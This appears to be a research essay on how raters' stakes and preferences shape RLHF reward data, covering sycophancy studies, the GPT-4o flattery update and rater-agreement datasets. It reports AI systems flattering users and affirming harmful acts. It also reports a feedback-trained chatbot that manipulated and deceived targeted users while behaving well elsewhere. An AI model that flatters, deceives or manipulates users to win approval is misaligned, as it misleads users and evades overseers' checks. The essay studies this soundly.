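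Blinding can fail when other information reveals what is hidden, a weakness that Hertwig and colleagues illustrate with algorithms. A widely used hospital algorithm was not given patients' race, but it used past spending on care as a measure of health. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Similarly, a rater who knows a company's models well might recognize one from its style.

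Blinding can also remove information that a fair decision requires. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a risk score that ignores sex overestimates their risk. Raters who did not know that a student came from a poor family would have less reason to value an answer that mentioned the Pell Grant.

Hertwig and colleagues list possible reasons why organizations seldom use blinding. People may assume they can ignore biasing information, or fear that blinding will prevent them from using their experience, and organizations are slow to change. The assumption looks particularly doubtful, since telling participants in the lawsuit experiments about the bias did not reduce it.

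### A veil instruction for comparing two AI answers

No blinding procedure can make a landlord forget being a landlord, so an imagined veil may be the only kind available when a rater's stake comes from their own life. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether to withhold rent until the landlord repairs the heating. One answer helps the tenant press for repairs, and the other advises paying and waiting. An instruction to raters could read:

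> List the people these answers could affect, and what each person would gain or lose. Now imagine that you will be one of them, with an equal chance of being each, and that the chatbot will answer everyone in this situation the same way. Which answer would you want it to give? Then go back to the original question. Which answer is better, and why?

This follows Huang and colleagues' two steps but drops the request for a selfish answer that Martin and colleagues object to. Having raters list gains and losses before they choose also fits a recommendation in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) that raters state their criteria before committing to an answer. In the paper's experiments, raters did not notice when their preferences had been swapped.

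Whoever writes the instruction has to decide what odds raters should assume of being each party. If a landlord has 40 tenants, an equal chance of being each person gives the landlord's interests a weight of 1 in 41, while an equal chance of holding each role gives them a weight of 1 in 2, and neither choice is neutral. The instruction also should not be used to settle facts. Whether the law lets a tenant withhold rent does not depend on what people would want behind a veil, so raters should judge accuracy separately. And if a developer wants to know what tenants or landlords prefer for themselves, the veil would hide those preferences.

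The veil may be better suited to choosing rules than to rating single answers. Iason Gabriel, one of Weidinger's coauthors, has argued that the public can understand and debate principles more easily than large collections of individual choices. Coyne describes a 2022 DeepMind project in which raters judged whether answers broke rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". In such a system, people could choose the rules behind a veil, and raters would only check whether an answer followed them. A rater's own interests would then affect the ratings less, though they could still have some effect where the rules are vague.

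No published study appears to have tested a veil instruction in RLHF. Weidinger and colleagues did not train a model on their participants' choices, and the audit that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose covers the conditions in which raters work, not veil instructions. The wording of such an instruction would probably matter. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often construct preferences on the spot from cues in the context, especially on questions of value. A veil instruction could therefore create a preference in a rater who has no settled view, instead of correcting an existing one. In Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis of RLHF data, removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts.

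A good test would randomly assign raters to gain from an answer, lose from it or have no stake, and give half of each group the veil instruction. Suppose that without the instruction, the three groups choose the answer 62%, 18% and 38% of the time, as in the earlier worked example. If the veil only removes bias, all three groups should be near 38% with it. If they are all near 60%, the instruction has pushed everyone toward a particular view. The ventilator study could not separate these two effects because it had no disinterested group. The analysis should also keep raters who misunderstand the instruction, since a developer would be training on their answers too.

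## Chatbot users rating answers about their own conduct

Someone who asks a chatbot whether they were right to skip a friend's wedding has a stake in the answer, because it may clear or blame them. If they click thumbs-up, the developer receives a rating from the person with the most to gain, while the friend has no chance to rate the answer.

### How often chatbots side with the user

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how often people and 11 language models affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

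For the advice requests, humans approved 39% of the time. The published chart shows each model's difference from that rate, which averaged 48%, apparently in percentage points, so the models' approval rate would be about 87%. The models sided with the Reddit posters 51% of the time and approved of 47% of the harmful acts. The Reddit comparison is less informative than it looks because the researchers selected posters whom the community had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero by design and the models could only err in the poster's favor.

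Shaoshuai Meng's letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, questioned the human baseline. Meng argued that popular online comments may not reflect real-life conversation, in which people are also likely to flatter (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). In their response to the letter, Cheng and colleagues wrote that the right baseline depends on the role an AI is playing. They had chosen people "with no personal stake in the conflict" because users often treat a chatbot as a neutral outsider. They left open whether friends agree with a user more or less often than strangers do. A user who wants an outside opinion does not get one from a chatbot that flatters, even if friends flatter just as much.

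### What affirmation does to users and their ratings

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of that person's conduct. The first experiment also varied how warm the reply sounded, and the second varied whether participants thought a human or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. The table shows the effect of affirming replies in points on a seven-point scale.

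| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants who read an affirming reply were more certain they had been right, were less willing to make amends, and rated the reply more highly than those who read a disapproving one. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one.

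Changing the tone made no significant difference to these judgments. Participants rated a reply more highly if they thought a person had written it, but they were just as easily swayed when they thought it came from an AI. They often described the affirming chatbots as "objective" or "fair". This suggests the high ratings were sincere, as one would expect from a self-serving bias.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and left out neutral replies because participants tended to read them as approval. The gap could therefore come partly from criticism making people reconsider. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Cheng, used a separate step to strip affirming language from a neutral chatbot's replies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. In a test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with an affirming chatbot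 did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. The earlier experiments measured different outcomes, so the results do not contradict each other, but the later findings make it less certain that affirmation alone hardens people's views. A developer who compares an approving answer with a critical one will still find that users rate the approving answer higher.

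### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave such ratings more influence in an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which it finished releasing on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On April 27 the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

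OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including to how the model used memory and recent data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

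OpenAI's usual tests did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the positive results from users.

Users' approval had thus helped train the model and justify its release. If users like being flattered, a model that flatters them will score better in a trial that measures what they like. The expert testers were less exposed to this problem because they judged the model against OpenAI's written principles.

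OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to recruit volunteers to test some models early and to base training more on users' long-term satisfaction. It proposed letting users choose among several personalities, but this might not reduce sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabeled affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one.

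The episode is valuable evidence because it involved a widely used product, but it does not isolate the effect of users' ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report training a version without the thumbs signal. Users also rate answers about recipes and computer code, so the episode cannot show how much of the flattery came from their stake in questions about their own conduct.

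### How optimization amplifies a preference for agreement

Researchers had linked sycophancy to preference data before the GPT-4o update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants. According to Shapira and colleagues, that study also found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues explain how training can turn such a modest preference into a large change in behavior.

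Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and each possible answer either endorses or corrects it. Only comparisons between an endorsing answer and a correcting one can lead the reward model to score one group higher on average. If the log-odds that a rater picks the endorsing answer, averaged over all such pairs, are positive, a reward model that fits the choices well will give endorsing answers the higher average score.

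This average can be negative even when endorsing answers win most comparisons, because a few outstanding corrections can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose raters choose the endorsing answer 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs, but only 1% of the time in the rest, where the correction is superb. Endorsing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds are about −0.09.

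Training then reweights the answers by exp(β × score), as in the earlier worked example, with β again the strength of the optimization. Let E be the average of exp(β × score) among endorsing answers, and C the same average among correcting ones. If the model endorsed the mistake with probability p before training, the new probability is

p × E / (p × E + (1 − p) × C)

Endorsement becomes more common whenever E is larger than C. When optimization is weak, E is generally larger if endorsing answers have the higher average score. When optimization is strong, the exponential gives far more weight to the highest-scoring answers, so a few of them can determine which is larger.

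For example, suppose every answer that corrects the mistake scores 0, while 90% of answers that endorse it score −0.5 and the other 10% score +2. Endorsing answers then average −0.25. If half of the model's answers initially endorsed the mistake, optimization with β = 0.5 lowers that share slightly, to 49%, but β = 2 raises it to 85%. Strong enough optimization can therefore produce a flattering model even when the reward model gives honest answers higher scores on average. The result also depends on the initial share of endorsing answers. If it were only 1%, β = 2 would raise it to about 6%.

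Recruiting users with opposing views does not solve the problem, because each user rates the answer to their own question. If two friends quarrel and each asks the chatbot about it, both may reward it for taking their side, even though they would disagree about which of them a single answer should favor. The reward model can then learn to score agreement highly, whoever is asking.

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that subtracts a penalty from the score of every answer that endorses a false belief. If E is larger than C, the penalty is

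λ = (1/β) × ln(E / C)

Otherwise the penalty is zero. In the example with β = 2, it is about 0.88, which brings endorsement back to 50%. They prove that this is the smallest change to the trained model that stops optimization from increasing endorsement, with size measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Because a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, they also derive a single penalty that prevents an increase on average.

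The correction has not been tested in this exact form, though Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy. It also does not remove any flattery the model showed before this stage of training. Most importantly for personal advice, it requires the developer to know which beliefs are false. A developer can check whether Nice is the capital of France, but not who was right in a quarrel that only one side has described.

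Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, trained a small language model with AI judges that scored answers for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One set of scoring instructions rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the researchers compared instructions that promoted the value with instructions that promoted its opposite. The gap in unwarranted agreement was 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps and 2.95 after 1,000. They had deliberately picked values likely to encourage agreement, so the result shows amplification but not how common it is.

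Training on user feedback can also produce behavior worse than flattery. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by language models. The chatbot encouraged one user to skip medication after an organ transplant, and falsely told another that it had booked a restaurant table. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, the chatbot learned to identify those users and treat everyone else properly. A developer who looked only at average behavior could easily miss this.

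The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy. Extra safety training and filtering by an AI judge helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the users were simulated, the study shows what this kind of training can teach a model, but it doesn't measure how often real users would reward such behavior.

### The case for giving users what they want

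There is a good argument that a chatbot should still serve its users' interests as the users see them, because the product is for them and they usually know far more about their own situation than an outsider does. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, call users the best experts on answers to their own questions. For example, a user asking about a friendship may have known the friend for 20 years, while a stranger on Reddit reads one post about it.

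Users may also want comfort instead of a verdict, and feeling understood is a benefit. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who chose the affirming chatbot were more likely than others to say that it understood them best. On Coyne's account of raters' roles, self-interest is a legitimate part of the answer when a developer asks users what they prefer. A developer that overrules them has to claim to know better what is good for them, although it has commercial interests of its own. Meng adds that reducing sycophancy could make a chatbot seem less empathetic and less usable.

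Users may also be harder to mislead than critics fear. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,510 Americans faced decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and then some discussed the decision with a chatbot. About 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the user's initial leaning. Even so, the conversations brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with people who had no conversation. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite.

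The conversations also made participants more accurate on questions with a correct answer. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more affirming, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it. If so, user ratings would not necessarily push developers to make chatbots more and more flattering. But no participant asked about a quarrel of their own. In that situation, users have more reason to believe the flattery and less chance of finding out that it was wrong.

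Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of preference data and found that raters favored more agreeable answers only modestly, and often did so when the user's claim was valid. A developer who penalized all agreement would train a chatbot to disagree with users even when they are right.

### Absent friends and later regrets

The best objection to relying on users is that their choices affect people who do not rate the answers. The poorer students in the college-advice example supplied 20% of the ratings, but when a user asks about a quarrel with a friend, the friend supplies none, so no loss to the friend can lower the score. Cheng and colleagues found that affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, so these replies also gave users less reason to think about that loss.

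A lawyer can take a client's side because the opponent can hire another lawyer and a judge will hear both sides. When a user privately asks a chatbot about a dispute with a friend, nobody argues for the friend and no judge hears them both. If the friend consults the same chatbot, it may tell each of them that they were right, and each may then be less willing to apologize.

A user's interests can also change after the rating. People typically rate an answer moments after reading it, before they know whether the advice will end a friendship. Williams and colleagues point out that current training methods reward immediate approval even if harm appears later.

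Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom had 12 conversations with a chatbot about personal matters. In immediate ratings, people with an affirming chatbot consistently found the conversations more helpful than people with a neutral one did. But they ended up less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and the researchers had planned this measure as exploratory. They found no difference in how much time people spent with others. Cheng told her university's news service that she worries people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations (Stanford, 2026).

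OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could help with such regrets. A developer might ask users a month later whether they were still glad they followed the advice. But this would do little for the friend, because someone who ends a friendship after giving a chatbot a one-sided account of the quarrel may remain satisfied with the decision for years.

Screening out careless users would not solve either problem. Cai and Li propose showing users answers from two models of different quality and keeping the ratings of those who favor the better model often enough to seem attentive. This can catch users who click at random. But if the better model also flatters more, a user who always rewards flattery will seem especially attentive.

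A more promising approach is to use different raters for different questions. Users can say whether an answer was clear, addressed their problem and made them feel heard. Raters with no stake in the answer can judge whether it was fair to the other person, though they should be able to say when one side's account is not enough to decide.

### Self-interest or a liking for agreement

High ratings for affirming answers do not prove that users were protecting their own interests. People may like agreement even when they have little to gain from it. Someone who believes they behaved well may also rate an affirming answer highly because it seems accurate. Cheng and colleagues varied the answer but not the rater's stake. Every participant was, or imagined being, a party to the dispute, and no onlookers rated the same answers.

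People seem to penalize a chatbot for disagreeing with them even when they have not quarreled with anyone. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions with a chatbot, such as a ban on single-use plastics, and another 198 received feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated a chatbot that prioritized accuracy over agreement as less respectful and less satisfying than the same model without special instructions. Yet when a simulated user pressed both versions to accept wrong answers, the one that prioritized accuracy was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version.

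This study does not rule out self-interest, since people also like to be told that their opinions are right and their writing is good. But the versions of the chatbot that Naveed and Fain instructed to flatter users received no higher ratings than the ordinary version.

If users mainly wanted to be cleared of blame, affirmation should raise ratings more in real conflicts than in imagined ones. Cheng and colleagues found a smaller effect in real conflicts (0.46 points) than in imagined ones (0.64 and 0.90). However, outsiders had judged the person wrong in every imagined conflict, while the real conflicts were more varied. Participants in the real conflicts also held a conversation instead of reading a single reply.

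The preference data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyzed fit the self-interest explanation better. For each dataset, they took the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset and raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
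| HH-RLHF, paid workers in the role of users | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment, raters from five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Website users and paid workers were about equally likely to prefer answers that agreed with the user when the user's factual claim was valid. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, where a personal stake would probably matter most, website users favored agreement far more than paid workers did. But the datasets also differed in their prompts, instructions and participants, and some website users may have invented problems to test the models. The comparison therefore suggests, but does not establish, that self-interest plays a part.

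Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, but they have not tested this. A simple test would be to have prompt writers and strangers rate the same pairs of answers. If strangers chose the answers that affirmed the writer just as often, a general liking for supportive replies would be enough to explain the ratings. If the writers chose them more often, the cause could be their stake in the answer, their knowledge of the quarrel or their belief that they were right.

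Two more groups of raters would help separate these causes. Strangers who think the author was right share the author's belief but have no stake. The other person in the quarrel knows what happened and has the opposite stake. Self-interest would be the most likely explanation if authors favored affirmation more than the strangers who agreed with them did, and the other person favored it less than strangers in general did.

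Researchers could create small disputes in a laboratory, as the lawsuit experiments did, because they cannot randomly assign people to real quarrels. Two participants might work on a task together, be randomly assigned to benefit from different rules for dividing the bonus, and then disagree about which rule to use. Both participants and a group of onlookers would rate the same affirming, neutral and critical answers. Training one reward model on the participants' choices and another on the onlookers' would show how much of the difference between the groups carries over into the scores used to train a chatbot.

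## What disagreement among paid raters can and cannot show

Most paid raters are like those onlookers. They compare answers to other people's questions and earn the same wage whichever answer they choose. But many belong to groups that the answers affect. A rater who rents a home may judge a chatbot's advice to a landlord, and a rater with a disability may judge its jokes about disabled people. If such ties bias ratings, raters with different ties should disagree more than raters with the same ones. Researchers have found much disagreement among raters, and some of it correlates with who the raters are.

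### How often raters agree

In OpenAI's early work on RLHF, raters agreed about three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time for two raters choosing between two answers at random. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports 72% agreement among raters who compared summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports 73% among the raters who supplied the training data and 77% among a separate group who did not. The second group had not taken OpenAI's screening test, so the test does not seem to have increased agreement.

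*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's raters agreed with the company's researchers about 63% of the time, which it calls poor. This is lower than the OpenAI figures above, but it is not comparable with them because they measure agreement among raters. OpenAI's summarization raters agreed with its researchers 77% of the time on one set of comparisons, but their task was narrower than that of Anthropic's raters, who held open-ended conversations.

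Agreement also depends on how close the answers are in quality and what the developer asks. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest summary comparisons, 80% of the easiest and 95% of those they had discussed. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed 69% of the time when they judged only helpfulness and 67% when they judged only safety, but 62% when they gave one overall preference, perhaps because people who agree about each quality can still disagree about which matters more.

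None of these rates can reveal a bias that all the raters share. If a fraction p of a large pool chooses answer A, two randomly chosen raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The table applies this formula to the earlier example, in which B is better than A by 0.5 and a stake is worth 1.

| Raters | Choices for A | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| All disinterested | 38% | 53% |
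| All gain from A | 62% | 53% |
| Half gain, half lose | 40% | 52% |
| All lose from A | 18% | 70% |

The first two pools have the same rate of agreement among their raters, although the two pools prefer opposite answers. Raters in the last pool agree most, because they all benefit from the better answer. A developer who used agreement to measure quality would choose that pool and might then trust it on questions where its raters benefit from the worse answer.

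A small number of raters can supply most of the data. At one stage of Anthropic's project, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data, or 4% each on average. If a few of them were consistently biased, they could noticeably affect the trained model without changing the overall agreement rate much.

### Differences between groups of raters

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) examines disagreement about safety. The researchers had 123 US raters judge the same 350 chatbot conversations, in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot into unsafe replies. After they removed 19 raters for poor work, each conversation had 104 judgments, whereas most datasets have three to five. They balanced recruitment by age and by race or ethnicity so that they could compare groups.

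The study also compared the raters with in-house safety experts. The expert and the majority of raters disagreed on 34% of the conversations, and in nearly all of these the expert called the conversation unsafe while the majority called it safe. The experts' strictness is only weak evidence that a stake in the company's success doesn't make staff lenient, because these experts' job is to find risks.

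*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) combines these ratings with ratings of another 990 conversations. The combined data come from about 250 raters in the United States and India. Race or ethnicity alone made no clear difference for most groups, but it did in combination with other traits. For example, East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation as unsafe, though this figure appears to refer to odds. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to rate a conversation as unsafe.

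The estimated chance that an Indigenous rater would call a conversation unsafe was 20% if experts considered it benign and 53% if they considered it extreme. For White raters, the difference was 11 percentage points. However, only 10 raters identified as Indigenous, so the estimates for that group could reflect a few individuals. The paper also reports a strong effect of age but contradicts itself about whether older raters were stricter or more lenient.

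Aroyo and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Nitesh Goyal and colleagues that comes closer to testing whether a personal stake affects ratings. It found statistically significant differences in toxicity ratings between African American raters, LGBTQ raters and raters who belonged to neither group. People in the first two groups are frequent targets of abuse, so they have an interest in how strictly a system filters it. They may also recognize insults that outsiders miss, or friendly slang that outsiders mistake for abuse, so raters without that interest may be less accurate. Aroyo and colleagues cite research by Matan Halevy and colleagues on how bias against African American English in ratings carries over into models that detect hate speech.

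A person's experience may be more informative about their ratings than their group is. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each scored 150 requests to an AI from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum harm). The requests ranged from harmless to extreme, with most in between. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27% of the variation in scores. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when interactions between traits were included.

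Experience of online toxicity was among the strongest predictors of higher harm scores. Race, income and sexual orientation did not predict scores by themselves, though race and sexual orientation slightly changed how much weight people gave to harm to children. But experience of abuse, like group membership, gives raters both a stake and knowledge. The small share of variation that traits explained doesn't mean that stakes are unimportant, because the researchers chose requests that differed greatly in harmfulness, which limits how much any trait could explain.

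For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, on topics they chose, and scored the answers. Each person's scores link to a profile that includes age, gender, employment, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion and country, and a description of their values in their own words. Most preference data contain far less information about the raters. But because participants mostly rated answers to their own questions, a difference between two groups' scores could come from what they asked about.

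DICES, PRISM and PluriHarms do not record what a rater stood to gain or lose from an answer, and no study based on them assigned stakes at random. PRISM's conversations may reveal some stakes, such as a participant's dispute with an employer. Researchers could label these cases afterward, but they would still be comparing different people with different problems.

Using a group as a proxy for a stake can also make the stake's effect look smaller than it is. Suppose an answer about rent benefits tenants, who choose it 62% of the time, while everyone else chooses it 38% of the time. If 60% of younger raters and 20% of older raters are tenants, younger raters will choose it 52.4% of the time and older raters 42.8%. A dataset that recorded age but not housing would show a gap of 9.6 points, although the effect of the stake is 24 points.

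### Whether ratings reflect preferences at all

Some disagreement may not reflect differences in raters' groups, stakes or values. Ghafouri and colleagues question whether ratings reflect stable preferences, partly because of survey research such as Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Some people answer just to be cooperative. Others have stable opinions but interpret the question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, they can disagree consistently without having different interests or values.

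Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of unstable scoring in two of the datasets above. In PRISM, they identified 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges in which the same person had scored both. In about 20% of these pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant scored the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, 17% of scores for requests with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

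These figures may exaggerate how arbitrary the ratings are. PRISM participants moved a slider without seeing the number, and in the opening round they scored up to four answers side by side, so the same greeting could reasonably seem better next to worse alternatives. The PluriHarms comparison used only three pairs of requests, and one researcher judged the requests in each pair equivalent. But these limitations don't easily explain a swing from 0 to 100.

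The finding that dropping inconsistent raters reversed 18.6% of majority harm judgments is less secure. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each PluriHarms request and recorded whether most of them scored it as harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority for 17 of the 150 requests, or 11%, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11 requests. The published figure is close to the two counts combined, which come to 28 requests, or 18.7%.

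Nobody rated the same PluriHarms request twice, so the researchers measured inconsistency by comparing how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied within random sets of that rater's scores. This measure is questionable because requests within a theme can range from mild to extreme, so a rater who distinguishes carefully between them could look inconsistent. The less consistent half of raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so filtering them out might remove a more permissive point of view as well as careless work.

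In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu tested whether raters would notice if someone changed their choices. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 data. After four of the comparisons, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it and asked them to explain why it was better. They did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate" although it described Lucifer as a planet.

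Psychologists call this choice blindness. It shows that a rater's explanation is poor evidence of why they chose an answer, so asking raters whether self-interest influenced them would reveal little. Wu never asked participants to make the same comparison again, so we don't know whether their original choices were arbitrary. A reader can choose between two short, unfamiliar texts for a good reason and then forget which one they chose. Some participants may also have noticed the swaps without objecting. About 40% showed some awareness of them, and nine described the swapping in a questionnaire afterward although they had not challenged any of their own swaps.

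Raters with a stake in the outcome may be more likely to notice when their choices are swapped. Wu cites an earlier experiment in which people missed 67% of swaps involving their own moral attitudes. If people remember choices better when they care about the subject, the 91% figure applies mainly to raters who have little reason to care which answer wins.

### Noise, strain and self-interest

A stake shared by raters can reverse which response a reward model learns to prefer, whereas unstable ratings only weaken the preference. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who considers some comparisons carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. If 62% of careful choices favor A and a fifth of all choices are coin tosses, A wins about 60% of the time. More coin tosses would bring that figure closer to 50%, but never below it.

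Because preferences have no correct answer to check against, Liu and colleagues propose monitoring raters' self-consistency. Like Cai and Li's screening of users, this would not catch someone who consistently chooses the answer that benefits them. Suppose 30 of 100 raters have a stake and choose consistently, while 28 of the others choose inconsistently. Removing those 28 would make the data look cleaner, but it would also raise the share of raters with a stake from 30% to 42%, which could make self-interested bias worse.

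Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider another systematic influence, the strain of the work. They predict that raters who spend long periods with distressing material will come to prefer answers that validate a person's feelings immediately and delay advice. If this affected 20% of ratings and shifted those choices by 15 percentage points, the overall shift would be 3 points. They propose an audit that gives models 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, and measures how quickly and strongly the answers offer validation.

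A proposed pilot would compare three successive training stages of Tulu 3, an open language model. This could show whether validation increased after preference training, but not whether strained raters caused the increase. The most direct test would check whether raters' preferences change as they see more distressing content, but companies keep the necessary work histories private. Most public evidence of strain also comes from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot answers. The same work histories would help researchers study raters' stakes in the AI behavior they judge, because they could show whether a rater's choices changed after a new assignment or client.

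### The missing experiment

Existing datasets cannot separate the effect of a rater's stake from the effects of their knowledge, values or mood. Repeating the bonus dispute proposed above with paid raters instead of chatbot users could separate them, again with a reward model trained on each group's choices.

Participants would first transcribe a few clear recordings and a few noisy ones to learn how hard each kind is. They would then join a team that had earned a bonus and be randomly assigned to one of three pay groups. One group would receive the pay of a high-output worker, another that of a low-output worker, and the third a flat fee. All three groups would compare the same pairs of AI answers about how to divide the bonus. In each pair, one answer would recommend pay by output and the other equal pay.

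Participants would know in advance that, after the ratings, a computer would pick one pair at random and toss a coin to decide which recommendation to follow. The first two groups would benefit from different answers but have no reason to misreport strategically. In a second version, the ratings could determine the payment. Any additional bias in that version would suggest strategic misreporting.

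The raters would judge which recommendation was fairer and, separately, which answer was clearer. A stake gives raters no legitimate reason to judge clarity differently, so a difference in their clarity judgments would suggest that they rate everything about an answer more favorably when it pays them. The two kinds of answer should be equally long on average. Wu found that reward models scored longer answers somewhat higher, and did so more strongly when he corrupted some of the training data.

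Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of comparisons at least 20 items later. With 50 comparisons per person, that means three or four repeats, enough to measure each group's consistency but not each individual's. Unstable preferences alone could not create a difference between randomly assigned groups. But if raters form their preferences as they make each comparison, their own pay could influence those preferences. The experiment would capture this effect too, and the repeats would show whether it was strongest among people whose choices varied.

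### How many raters it would need

The required sample size depends on the size of the shift the researchers want to detect. In the Masters qualification experiment, the difference between workers who passed and those who failed was equivalent to about 0.85 on the log-odds scale. If each group accounted for half of that difference, each would differ from onlookers by roughly 0.4, enough to raise the share choosing an option from 50% to 60%. A small bonus matters less to workers than access to better-paid work, so a shift of 5 percentage points is a more cautious target.

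Ratings by the same person are not independent, because someone who believes in equal pay will tend to choose it every time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk account for this with a standard formula that multiplies the required number of ratings by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of ratings per rater, here 50, and ρ is the correlation between ratings by the same rater. The table assumes an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% significance level, starting from an even split among onlookers.

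| Shift in choices | Independent ratings per group | Raters per group if ρ = 0.1 | Raters per group if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 4,353 | 514 | 1,367 |
| 5 points | 1,562 | 185 | 491 |
| 10 points | 385 | 46 | 121 |

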